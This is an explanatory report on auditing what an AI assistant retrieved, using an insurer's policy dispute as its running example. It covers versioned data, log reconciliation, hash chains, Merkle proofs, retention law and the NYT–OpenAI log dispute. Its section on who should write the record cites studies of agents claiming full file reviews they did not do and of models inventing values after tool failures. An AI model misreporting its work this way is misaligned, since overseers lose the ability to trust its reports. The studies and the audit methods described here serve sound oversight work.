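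Scientists had this problem before auditors of AI systems did. A researcher who uses part of a growing database, such as last spring's readings from a network of soil sensors, needs to cite the readings as they were when she used them, even if someone later corrects them. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, published a method for this in 2015, and Rauber and Parsons (2025) revised it in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*. The method has four steps.

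1. The database keeps earlier versions of its data and stamps each change with the time when the change became visible.
2. When somebody runs a query that they may want to cite, the database stores the query, the time it ran, a checksum of the result and a permanent identifier. The checksum works like the result hash in the P-118 record.
3. To recover the data, the database runs the stored query against the data as of that time and compares the new checksum with the old one.
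4. When the data moves to a new system, its keepers convert the stored queries too and check that they still produce the same results.

If the insurer used this method, the query would get one identifier on 3 March and a different one on 10 March, because the result had changed. The database could also show the difference between the two results, which here is row C-3.

A mismatched checksum shows that something differs but not what. A different row order is enough to cause a mismatch, so Rauber and Parsons recommend that the database put every result into a fixed order before computing the checksum.

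Rauber and Parsons accept saved copies of results as an extra precaution but not as a substitute for versioned data, because the copies are cumbersome to manage and waste storage. That objection is strong for a dataset with millions of readings but much weaker for P-118, where the result is two short rows and a saved copy would still be useful if the rerun failed. They also advise against keeping only a log of changes, because the operator would have to halt the database and undo later changes to recreate an earlier state.

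The method needs one adjustment for AI systems, which is to store the query behind every answer. Rauber and Parsons let users decide which queries to keep, since a scientist knows which data went into a paper, but the insurer cannot know in advance which of its assistant's answers a customer will dispute.

### Document collections and embedding indexes

The insurer's policy booklets change too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version number and an indexing time with each passage, so that an auditor can tell which version the model saw. But the update procedure it describes deletes all of a document's old passages before adding the new ones, so the version number is useful only if somebody has kept the old booklet. The indexing time can mislead because in some vector databases a new passage is not searchable immediately.

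Even with every old text preserved, a search may not return the same passages. Keyword search engines often rank results with a formula called BM25, which gives more weight to rare words. If a collection has *N* passages and *n* of them contain a word, one part of the word's weight is

ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Suppose the booklets have 1,000 passages, of which 10 contain "flood" and 100 contain "damage". The weights are 4.56 for "flood" and 2.30 for "damage". The insurer then adds 200 passages that all contain "flood" and never "damage". The weight of "flood" falls to 1.74, and the weight of "damage" rises to 2.48. In a search for "flood damage", an old passage containing only "flood" used to rank above a similar one containing only "damage". It now ranks below that passage, although neither has changed. Removing the new passages from the results would not restore the old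 order.

*Reproducible Hybrid Time-Travel Retrieval in Evolving Corpora* (Staudinger, Piroi and Rauber, 2024) applies the Research Data Alliance's method to this problem. A standard search engine handles live searches, while a separate database keeps a dated copy of the index and can recalculate the word statistics for any past moment. The researchers added 520,000 German Wikipedia articles in 26 batches and ran 400 queries after each batch. In 10,400 queries, the search engine and the database produced different rankings only once, when two articles with almost equal scores swapped places. The stored hash let the software detect and correct the error.

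The dated copy roughly doubled the storage for the index. Its queries took between 2 and 20 seconds, which is acceptable for an occasional audit, while a live search took about 0.08 seconds. The test only added articles, which is easier to handle than editing or deleting them. Staudinger and colleagues left vector search for later work.

*LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) covers vector search. The system keeps current passages in a fast index and every version of every passage in cheaper storage. A typical search of current passages took 65 milliseconds, and a search of past ones took 1.2 seconds. To search as of a past date, the system selects the passages that were current then before ranking them. If it ranked all versions first and kept the top five, newer versions could fill all five places and exclude the passage the model had seen.

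All 20 historical queries in Prajapati's test returned the right versions, but the test used only 100 synthetic documents on one laptop. The system's live searches use an approximate index, whereas its historical searches compare the query with every passage from the chosen date. A historical search may therefore return a passage that the live search missed, so it shows an auditor what was available to find, not necessarily what the model received. The software also ignores capitalization when it checks whether a passage has changed. An edit from "flood" to "Flood" would not count as a new version, even though contracts often use a capital to mark a defined term.

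Old versions can also harm live answers if they stay in the main index. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), ordinary retrieval ranked the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5 of some software highest for a question about version 2.0. In the paper's tests, organising the index by version and filtering for the right one improved results by 21 to 47 points.

To repeat a vector search, the auditor also needs a working copy of the embedding model, not just its name in the log. Rauber and Parsons advise against including similarity scores in stored queries, since the scores can depend on the exact software and its numerical precision. For vector search, this dependence is another reason to save the returned passages and their scores as well as the index.

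### Schemas, permissions and business rules

An as-of query can fail or return misleading results even when every row has a complete history. Suppose the insurer renames the column `cover` on 8 March and replaces "flood" with separate codes for river and surface water. The logged query no longer runs, and an auditor who rewrites it needs to know what the old values meant. So the insurer must keep dated versions of the schema (the definition of the tables and columns) and any code lists.

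Permissions matter because the auditor's account can probably read more than the assistant's could. An as-of query from that account might return a row that the assistant wasn't allowed to see, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the assistant missed it. To repeat the retrieval fairly, the auditor has to apply the permission rule and the list of customer K-204's policies as they stood on 3 March. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes a method for testing workplace agents at chosen moments in a simulated past. The method stores each record with its creation time and the people who may see it.

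Business rules determine whether the assistant acted properly. Suppose that from 8 March the assistant must check for pending applications before it lists a customer's covers. The answer of 3 March breaks that rule, although the rule did not exist yet. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a paper on enforcing company rules for AI agents, distinguishes running the current software on saved inputs from reconstructing the decision under the policy version that applied to the original request. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant broke a rule on 3 March needs the reconstruction.

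*Quipu* (Brown, 2026) describes a store that can replay past decisions. The store holds facts about things and their relationships, and for each fact and rule it keeps both the time it was valid and the time it was recorded. Before accepting a new fact, the store checks whether the resulting state would satisfy the rules. It then saves a signed verdict, even if it refuses the fact. To replay a decision, the software looks up the data and rules as they stood at the time of the decision and evaluates them again.

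Brown tested this with a scripted series of writes in which one rule changed partway through. The run produced 56 recorded decisions. In 50 of them, the store had recorded the rules as satisfied, and the replay under the old rules gave the same result each time. Under the new rule, all 50 came out as unsatisfied, so an auditor with only the latest rules would have wrongly reported 50 violations.

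The other six decisions were refusals. Quipu keeps the verdict on a refused write but discards the write itself, so the replay could confirm which rules had applied but could not recompute the verdicts. An insurer that wants to re-examine refused queries would have to log their full text and parameters.

The result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is little evidence of how often it would help in practice. Brown built the store, wrote the test and chose the rule change. The test is synthetic and involves no language model. Repeating it adds no new cases, because a fixed seed makes every run identical. All 50 verdicts also depended on the same rule change, so they are closer to one successful demonstration than to 50. The verdicts concerned whether to accept new facts, not what to retrieve.

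Brown ran the audit on real records of five decisions by another of his tools, which checks proposed edits to software. This small trial exposed a more practical problem, because the tool had been enforcing a limit from its local settings that was not among the rules in the store. Dated rules in a database cannot explain a refusal based on a rule stored elsewhere, so the insurer would also have to keep versions of any rules in its assistant's program code, settings and prompts.

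## Showing that the log is complete and unaltered

Preserved data lets an auditor check a logged query, but the customer in the P-118 dispute may not trust the log, since the insurer's software wrote it. The assistant may have made another lookup that left no entry. Someone may have changed an entry after the dispute began. Or the entry may have been false from the start, perhaps because a bug recorded the wrong policy number. Tamper-evident logging reveals only later changes. An auditor needs a second record from a different source to find missing or false entries.

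### Who should write the record

Four parts of the system could record a retrieval. One is a gateway, a separate service that queries pass through on their way to the database.

| Writer | What it can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own account of what it looked up | The account may be wrong or invented |
| Application | The query, the result and the model call that received it | Bugs, or an operator who wants to hide something |
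| Gateway | Every request that passes through it | Requests that take another route |
| Database | Every query that reaches it | No link to the conversation or the model's input |

The model's own account of what it read is the weakest evidence. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared their final reports with the recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap in its report. The agents were reviewing files, not querying databases, but an auditor who relied on their reports would have made the same kind of mistake about what the system had seen.

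Models also misreport failed retrievals. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported it. When the tool reported success but blanked out the value, 45.3% of responses gave a value anyway or a false reason for withholding it. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. Requiring the model to label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of misreporting from 14.1% to 0.87%.

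A transcript can contain a query that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong answers from commercial models in runs without a tool result. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call, so the answer contained the result the model predicted.

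The application is a better source because it sends the query and receives the rows, but it can leave things out too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the records that agent software writes about its own runs. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, saved records that looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had requested. When a model requested several calls at once, for example, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The paper also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

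For the insurer, the application should write the full record, because only the application can link the rows to the conversation. The database or a gateway should keep a shorter record for comparison, and different staff should control that record. If the same administrator can edit both records, a match between them is much weaker evidence that the log is complete and unaltered.

### Reconciling two logs

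Suppose the database's own log contains 10,000 queries under the assistant's identity over 50 days, while the assistant's log contains 9,940. The auditor can reconcile the two logs as follows.

1. Fix the scope. Both logs must cover the same period, the same databases and the same account. If other programs share the assistant's account, their queries will inflate the database's count.
2. Match individual queries. The application can attach its retrieval identifier, such as R-5521, to each query as a comment, so that the identifier appears in both logs. Without one, the auditor has to match on query text, parameters and time, which is less reliable when the same query runs often.
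3. List what remains on each side and look for an explanation.

In this example, all 9,940 entries in the assistant's log have a match, which leaves 60 queries that appear only in the database's log.

| Explanation | Queries | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries after a dropped connection | 24 | The same query, milliseconds apart |
| Connection tests | 15 | `SELECT 1`, which reads no table |
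| An engineer using the assistant's account | 9 | The address of the engineer's computer |
| Different timestamps at the end of the period | 5 | A matching entry just after the cut-off |
| None yet | 7 | |

The last seven could change the audit's conclusion. Suppose one of them ran at 10:15:01 on 3 March and read the table of pending applications for P-118. If that table held an application for flood cover, the assistant may have had information about it, even though row C-3 did not exist yet. The database's log normally records the query but not the rows it returned, so the auditor would need an as-of query on the applications table to see what the lookup could have returned.

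The auditor also has to check that every entry in the assistant's log has a match in the database's log. An entry that appears only in the assistant's log may describe a result from a cache, a query to a replica whose log the auditor does not have, or a lookup that never happened. Comparing totals can miss these entries. If the assistant's log omitted 60 of 10,000 real queries and included 60 invented ones, both logs would show 10,000.

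Zhao and colleagues prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that the second record is necessary. The assistant's log would be the same in two possible histories, one in which it made only the logged queries and one in which it also made a forbidden query and left it out of the log. So no rule based only on this log can reliably establish that every query was allowed. Signatures don't help, because the same signed entries verify in both histories.

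Zhao and colleagues also point out that a claim such as "the assistant made no forbidden queries" is easier to refute than to support. A single authenticated forbidden query refutes it. To support it, the auditor needs an independent record that would have captured any forbidden query, such as the log of a gateway that no query can bypass.

An unmatched action is not always the agent's. In a worked example from the same paper, a signed agent log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway recorded four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao and colleagues class that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The engineer's nine queries would also be hard to attribute if the database did not record network addresses.

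### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents, sometimes used a file without properly recording the access in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he found this by chance while testing a product that relied on the log. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the file's name was missing. A record without the name still counts towards coverage, but it cannot show who read which document.

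*Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database records that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025. According to Pistachio, the company declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It first said that customers did not need to act, and later that the flaw was not "critical". It also told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Korman objected that companies use these logs in investigations and lawsuits, and that the logs of anyone who had used Copilot before the fix might be incomplete. The objection is strong because fixing the software does not restore details missing from earlier log entries, and an auditor unaware of the flaw could take a missing file name as evidence that nobody opened the file.

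Gaps in logging can also return after they are fixed. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not recording some administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. In October 2025, Datadog retested and confirmed that Microsoft had fixed the logging of all four actions Datadog had reported, but two of them later stopped appearing consistently. A simple precaution is to run a few known retrievals every night and check that each one appears in the log with all its fields.

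### Hash chains and signatures

Hash chains use fingerprints like the result hash in the P-118 record. Finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous entry's fingerprint.

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

Suppose someone removes theft cover from the result in entry 2. When an auditor recomputes the chain, the new value of h2 will not match the stored one. To hide the change, the person would have to replace h2 and every later hash.

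Anyone who controls the whole log can do that, possibly in seconds. Cutting entries off the end is even easier because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, any initial part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The usual remedy is an outside witness. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article about an open-source logging tool, explains that the witness needs to store only two numbers from time to time, the count of entries and the latest hash. If a customer's lawyer had received both at noon on 3 March, the insurer could not later change or remove the 10:15 entry without creating a mismatch with those numbers.

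A digital signature adds evidence of who produced an entry. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But if the insurer holds the private key, it can change an entry and sign it again. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log does not show that it was unaltered before it was signed.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. With eight entries, an auditor who has entry 3 and the root needs three more hashes to check the entry: h4 (for entry 4), h12 (for entries 1 and 2) and h5678 (for entries 5 to 8).

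```
h3    = H(entry 3)
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the computed root matches the one the insurer published earlier, entry 3 was in the log in exactly that form.

The proof needs one hash for each level of pairs in the tree. A log with 1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup>) entries has 20 such levels, so the auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash. The insurer can prove that the P-118 entry is in the log without showing the auditor any other customer's data.

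In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these methods by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, but missed changes to the last event because no later entry could expose them. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 events caught all ten. Neither method could detect an operator who kept two consistent versions of the log and showed them to different people. To detect this, they published the Merkle roots on a public blockchain, where the operator could not change them.

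The full system added a median of about 48 microseconds per event. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. An insurer may not need a blockchain if both sides trust a timestamping service or an outside auditor. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

### The integrity scale and its limits

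Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-step scale.

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes protect their contents |
| 2 | Hash-chained, so changing an entry breaks the later links |
| 3 | Signed, so an outside party can check entries or batches |

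The scale doesn't account for who holds the signing key or the latest hash. If the insurer keeps the key on its own server, its level 3 log may be weaker evidence than a level 2 log whose latest hash is sent to an outside witness every hour.

Level 3 protection adds little delay. Aegis, the interception layer from Nian and colleagues, has a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of the 1,000 test calls. These figures cover a network round trip and policy checks as well as signing and hash-chaining the records, so the signing itself probably accounts for only a small part. They come from the group's own tool, so independent measurements would be useful.

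Even the highest level protects only what the software wrote, which may be false. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's log and making the software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A separate process outside the agent software kept a second log, and comparing the two logs revealed the false records in all 28 runs. In a later test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

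It also matters where the second log is recorded. Dai and colleagues also made the software change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. A log of the model's traffic then contained the same false pass, but a log of the processes on the computer still held the failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. Similarly, if the insurer's software dropped the theft row before passing the result on, the application's log and the model's input would both show only fire cover. The auditor would need evidence from the database to find the missing row.

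No log can correct a false fact in the store. If an employee entered the wrong start date for flood cover, the database, the gateway and the application would all record the same wrong date, and every signature would still be valid.

### Proving that a query result is complete

The methods above protect the log of a query. A database can also return a proof that the query's result is correct and complete, if its operator published a fingerprint of the data beforehand.

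For simple lookups, a sorted Merkle tree is enough. Suppose the insurer sorts all its cover rows by policy number, builds a tree from them and publishes the root. For P-118, the database returns C-1 and C-2, along with the last row for P-117 and the first row for P-119. The hashes show that these four rows are consecutive in the tree, so the database has not left out any P-118 row. The proof relies on the rows being sorted correctly, and in this simple form it also reveals two rows about other customers.

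Zero-knowledge proofs let a server prove that it ran a computation correctly on the committed data without revealing other rows, and they can cover more complex queries. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) applies them to SQL and tests six queries from a standard business benchmark. Most of the computation goes into producing a proof. In *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for databases of linked records, the proofs stay under a megabyte and take milliseconds to check, but they take longer to produce as the database grows.

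Vector search is harder to prove because each step depends on the distances found so far. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for each proof by moving most of the work that depends on the size of the database into a preparation phase. For an index of one million vectors, its system took 0.8 seconds to prove a search. The proof was 16.5 kilobytes, and checking it took 40 milliseconds. With 100 million vectors, proving a search took 2.0 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay if a customer had to wait for it.

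*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) commits to each version of a vector collection and generates a proof only when someone challenges a result, so the server does not have to prove every search. This suits disputes, which concern few of an assistant's answers, but the operator has to keep old versions of the collection.

All these proofs apply to the data as committed, even if it is wrong or incomplete. Avramov and colleagues leave open whether the index was properly built. A proof from 3 March could show that fire and theft were the only covers recorded for P-118, although flood cover was already in force. It could not show that the application passed both rows to the model. An insurer that runs its own database can get similar assurance with less work from a separate query log and as-of queries. The proofs are more useful when another company runs the store and the insurer cannot inspect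 it.

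## Deciding what to keep, for how long and who may see it

Nobody can change a tamper-evident log without being detected, which makes it hard to remove a customer's details later. The insurer therefore has to decide what to record before it starts protecting the records. An auditor cannot investigate the complaint about flood cover if the insurer keeps too little, but a thief or a curious employee could read what every customer asked if it keeps everything.

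### What each kind of log exposes

A transcript holds whatever the user typed. A customer asking about P-118 may mention her divorce or paste in a neighbour's phone number, and no designer can list such details in advance. Software that removes them has to interpret ordinary text, so it will miss some and delete some harmless words.

In a query record, personal data sits in known fields, where a program can find it. But blanking the returned values does not make the record safe. If a health insurer's assistant searches for `member_id = 'K-204' AND condition = 'depression'` and gets no rows, the query still reveals that somebody wondered whether K-204 had depression. If a vector search record contains the user's question word for word, personal data can appear anywhere in that text, as it can in a transcript.

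GitLab can switch on expanded logging, which includes sensitive content, for a single user. This helps when a user reports a fault that keeps happening, but not when someone disputes an answer from last month, because expanded logging can't be switched on retroactively.

### Full content, selected fields, hashes and destroyable keys

The insurer has four main options for the P-118 retrieval.

| What the insurer keeps | Questions an auditor can still answer | Questions an auditor can no longer answer |
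|---|---|---|
| Full content: the query record and the transcript | What the query returned, what the customer read | Only those that no log could settle |
| Selected fields: time, policy number, predicates and row count | Which policy the software looked up, under what conditions, and how many rows came back | What the rows contained, what the assistant said |
| Row identifiers, row versions and a hash | Which rows came back, and whether a surviving copy of them is genuine | What the rows contained, if no copy survives |
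| Encrypted content with a destroyable key | Everything in the first row, while the key exists | Anything that depends on the encrypted part, once the key is gone |

The third option works well for database rows if the store has kept its version history. The auditor can look up version 1 of C-1 and C-2, compute the hash and compare it with the logged one. But nobody can reconstruct a lost transcript from its hash, because a common type of hash is 32 bytes long whether the original was two rows or a 40-kilobyte conversation.

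A hash can still reveal a short value. If policy numbers have at most six digits, there are about a million of them, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. The insurer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and storing that key elsewhere.

The last option is sometimes called crypto-shredding. The software gives each customer an encryption key, encrypts the content of that customer's entries and leaves a few fields, such as the time, readable. If it computes the hash chain over the encrypted text, destroying the key for K-204 makes the content of those entries unreadable without breaking the chain. The content in old backups becomes unreadable too, provided the backups don't include the key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million customers take up only 32 megabytes.

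Crypto-shredding cannot remove only the neighbour's phone number from K-204's chat, because the key unlocks the whole conversation. It also doesn't erase text that someone may have copied into a report or an email while the key existed.

Redaction removes less, but it can still remove information an auditor needs. If the insurer blanks out every customer number, an auditor can no longer check whether the assistant followed the rule that it may read only the customer's own policies. Replacing K-204 with the same invented code everywhere keeps the entries linked. Someone who holds the list of codes can still identify the customer, so the insurer has to restrict access to that list.

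### The storage a log needs

In an invented example, an insurer's assistants make one million retrievals a day. A query record like the fuller one for P-118 takes about 2 kilobytes, and a transcript with the model's full input takes 40. The insurer keeps them for 183 days, or about six months:

1,000,000 × 2 KB × 183 = 366 GB

1,000,000 × 40 KB × 183 = 7,320 GB, or about 7.3 TB

Six months may not be long enough. In England, for example, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract.

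| Entry | Size | 183 days | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and a hash | 0.2 KB | 37 GB | 438 GB |
| Query record | 2 KB | 366 GB | 4.4 TB |
| Full transcript | 40 KB | 7.3 TB | 88 TB |

These figures leave out backups and search indexes, which could make them several times larger. Even so, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 7.3 terabytes would cost about $146 a month. For most companies, the privacy risk of holding 183 million transcripts is a better reason than storage cost to keep less data.

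The insurer can also save space without losing evidence. If 36 of the 40 kilobytes are passages from its policy booklets, it can store each version of a passage once and link to it from the transcripts. That leaves 4 kilobytes per retrieval, or 732 gigabytes for 183 days. The booklets contain no personal data, so the insurer can keep them for decades and delete the conversations much sooner.

### What the law requires

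The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has three articles on logs. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in pricing life and health insurance for individuals. They probably would not apply to an assistant that only answers questions about flood cover.

| Article | Who it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Anyone designing a high-risk system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
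| 19 | Providers, who develop the system or put their name on it | Keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | The same |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

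Article 12 defines the events to record by their purpose, which is to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention queries, predicates or returned fields, so it does not prescribe a structured query log. It comes closest in its rules for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data for any search that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They need not include the input for a search that found nobody, although an auditor would need it to investigate a missed match.

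None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general start date, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

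A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it reached its final draft in June 2026, and StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still listed it as a final draft in September. The information model could make logs from different companies easier to compare, but the published summary describes a model of events and does not mention database queries.

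A European draft, EN 18229-1, refers to the international draft and is meant to support compliance with the AI Act. VDE, a German standards and engineering association, says the European draft's requirements include using risk management to identify which events to log. Two insurers could therefore follow the same standard and log different events.

Financial rules are often stricter about keeping records. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires stockbrokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Brokers who store them electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original after someone changes or deletes it. A hash alone would not meet that requirement. A broker's chat with a customer through an AI assistant could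 well count as a communication, but the rule does not prescribe a format for the database query used to produce the answer.

By contrast, the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data deleted in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs it for the purpose it was collected for. The company normally has one month to respond. Exceptions include data that the company needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. The insurer could therefore probably keep the P-118 entry while the customer is asking for her money back, but her claim would not justify keeping every other customer's transcripts in case they complain too. The right applies to both query records and transcripts, and does not prescribe a format for either.

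### The dispute over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could show how often it had reproduced their work.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). In January 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to make it preserve its logs, including those containing their articles. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", which included deleted chats that had nothing to do with newspapers.

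Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that the company held this data in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. The order did not cover the ChatGPT versions for large organisations and universities, and it had no effect on business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers. This protects those customers' privacy, but an auditor investigating one of their systems would have to rely on whatever the customer had logged.

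OpenAI had to preserve new chats until 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) then let it resume normal deletion, except for accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, apart from data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. To apply a regional exception like that, a company needs a record of where each request came from.

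The parties also disputed how many conversations OpenAI should disclose. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the first demand was for 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million and then accepted a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI also resisted handing over in full. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) quoted the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample's outputs were likely to contain relevant information. That would be roughly 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The letter also noted that the publishers had called it too burdensome to hand over 82,150 of their own chat logs.

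OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused. MediaPost reported that she considered the other chats relevant to OpenAI's defence. If the company argues that copying is rare, for example, the publishers need to see the ordinary chats as well as the suspicious ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the chats' relevance.

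The first version that OpenAI handed over, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), say that it still hid some of their own names and web domains, which were among the words they most needed to search for.

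In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order. They say it replaced more than a million conversations chosen for the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. By their account, the resulting sample under-represents chats in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages before answering, which matter most for showing how it used their current articles. They also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs, making them unsearchable. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company rejected the accusations and said it had spent millions of dollars on the process. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting in early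 November for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

Whichever side is right, the dispute shows that preparing transcripts as evidence can take a lot of work. An OpenAI engineer estimated that removing personal details from 20 million chats would take three to four weeks. The News Plaintiffs reply that OpenAI had already removed them from 78 million others by June 2023. OpenAI also told them that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A company that keeps logs for years should store a description of each field with them, since the engineers who remember what a field meant may have left.

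A structured retrieval log could have narrowed part of the search. If every entry had included a field for the domain of each page fetched, a short query would have found the chats that used the Times's website. It would not have found chats in which the model reproduced articles from its training, which the publishers are also suing over, because those involved no retrieval. It also would not have settled the argument about ordinary chats, since Wang wanted the publishers to see those as well.

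### Who may read the log

People without a court order might also read a transcript. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that they allege people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

The insurer can reduce such exposure by giving each group of staff only the parts of the log it needs. Engineers looking for slow or failed queries can work with times, row counts and error codes. A complaints handler needs the query records for one customer. Those records are often enough, because the returned rows may already explain a wrong answer. If they don't, the handler can ask a second person to approve access to the transcript of the relevant conversation only.

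The system should log these accesses as well, including searches. An employee who searches every transcript for a neighbour's name may learn something from the number of results without opening a transcript. The access log doesn't need to include the text of the transcripts, but it should record who searched, for what and for which case.

OpenAI says it gave the Times access to the 20 million chats under controls designed to prevent copying and printing of irrelevant material. Similar controls would suit an outside auditor in the P-118 case, who needs to read other customers' records only if the complaint involves more than one policy.

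### Deleting a fact from an agent's memory

Erasing a fact is harder when an agent keeps a memory between conversations, because the fact can be stored in several places. Islam and colleagues designed LEDGER to deal with this problem and tested it in late 2026. A language model extracts candidate facts from each conversation, such as which database a company's payment service runs on. Fixed rules then determine which value is current, which source to trust and what to delete.

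In one example, a user says on day 1 that the payment service runs on PostgreSQL 14, and a migration log on day 9 shows that it has moved to PostgreSQL 16. On day 12, the user says "forget the database". LEDGER erases both values, along with a conflicting one from an old document, and leaves a tombstone, a marker which shows that a fact was deleted but not what the fact was. From then on, the memory returns no answer to questions about the database, including questions about day 10.

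A larger version of the system, LEDGER+EP, also keeps the original messages, so it has to delete from those too. It removes:

- every message behind an erased value;
- every message that mentions an erased value;
- every earlier message that names the deleted property outright;
- every earlier message or tool call by the assistant that names the thing concerned, here the payment service.

Islam and colleagues accept that this can remove useful details, but they did not measure how many. A message can also remain if the model failed to extract its value and its text mentions neither the property nor an erased value.

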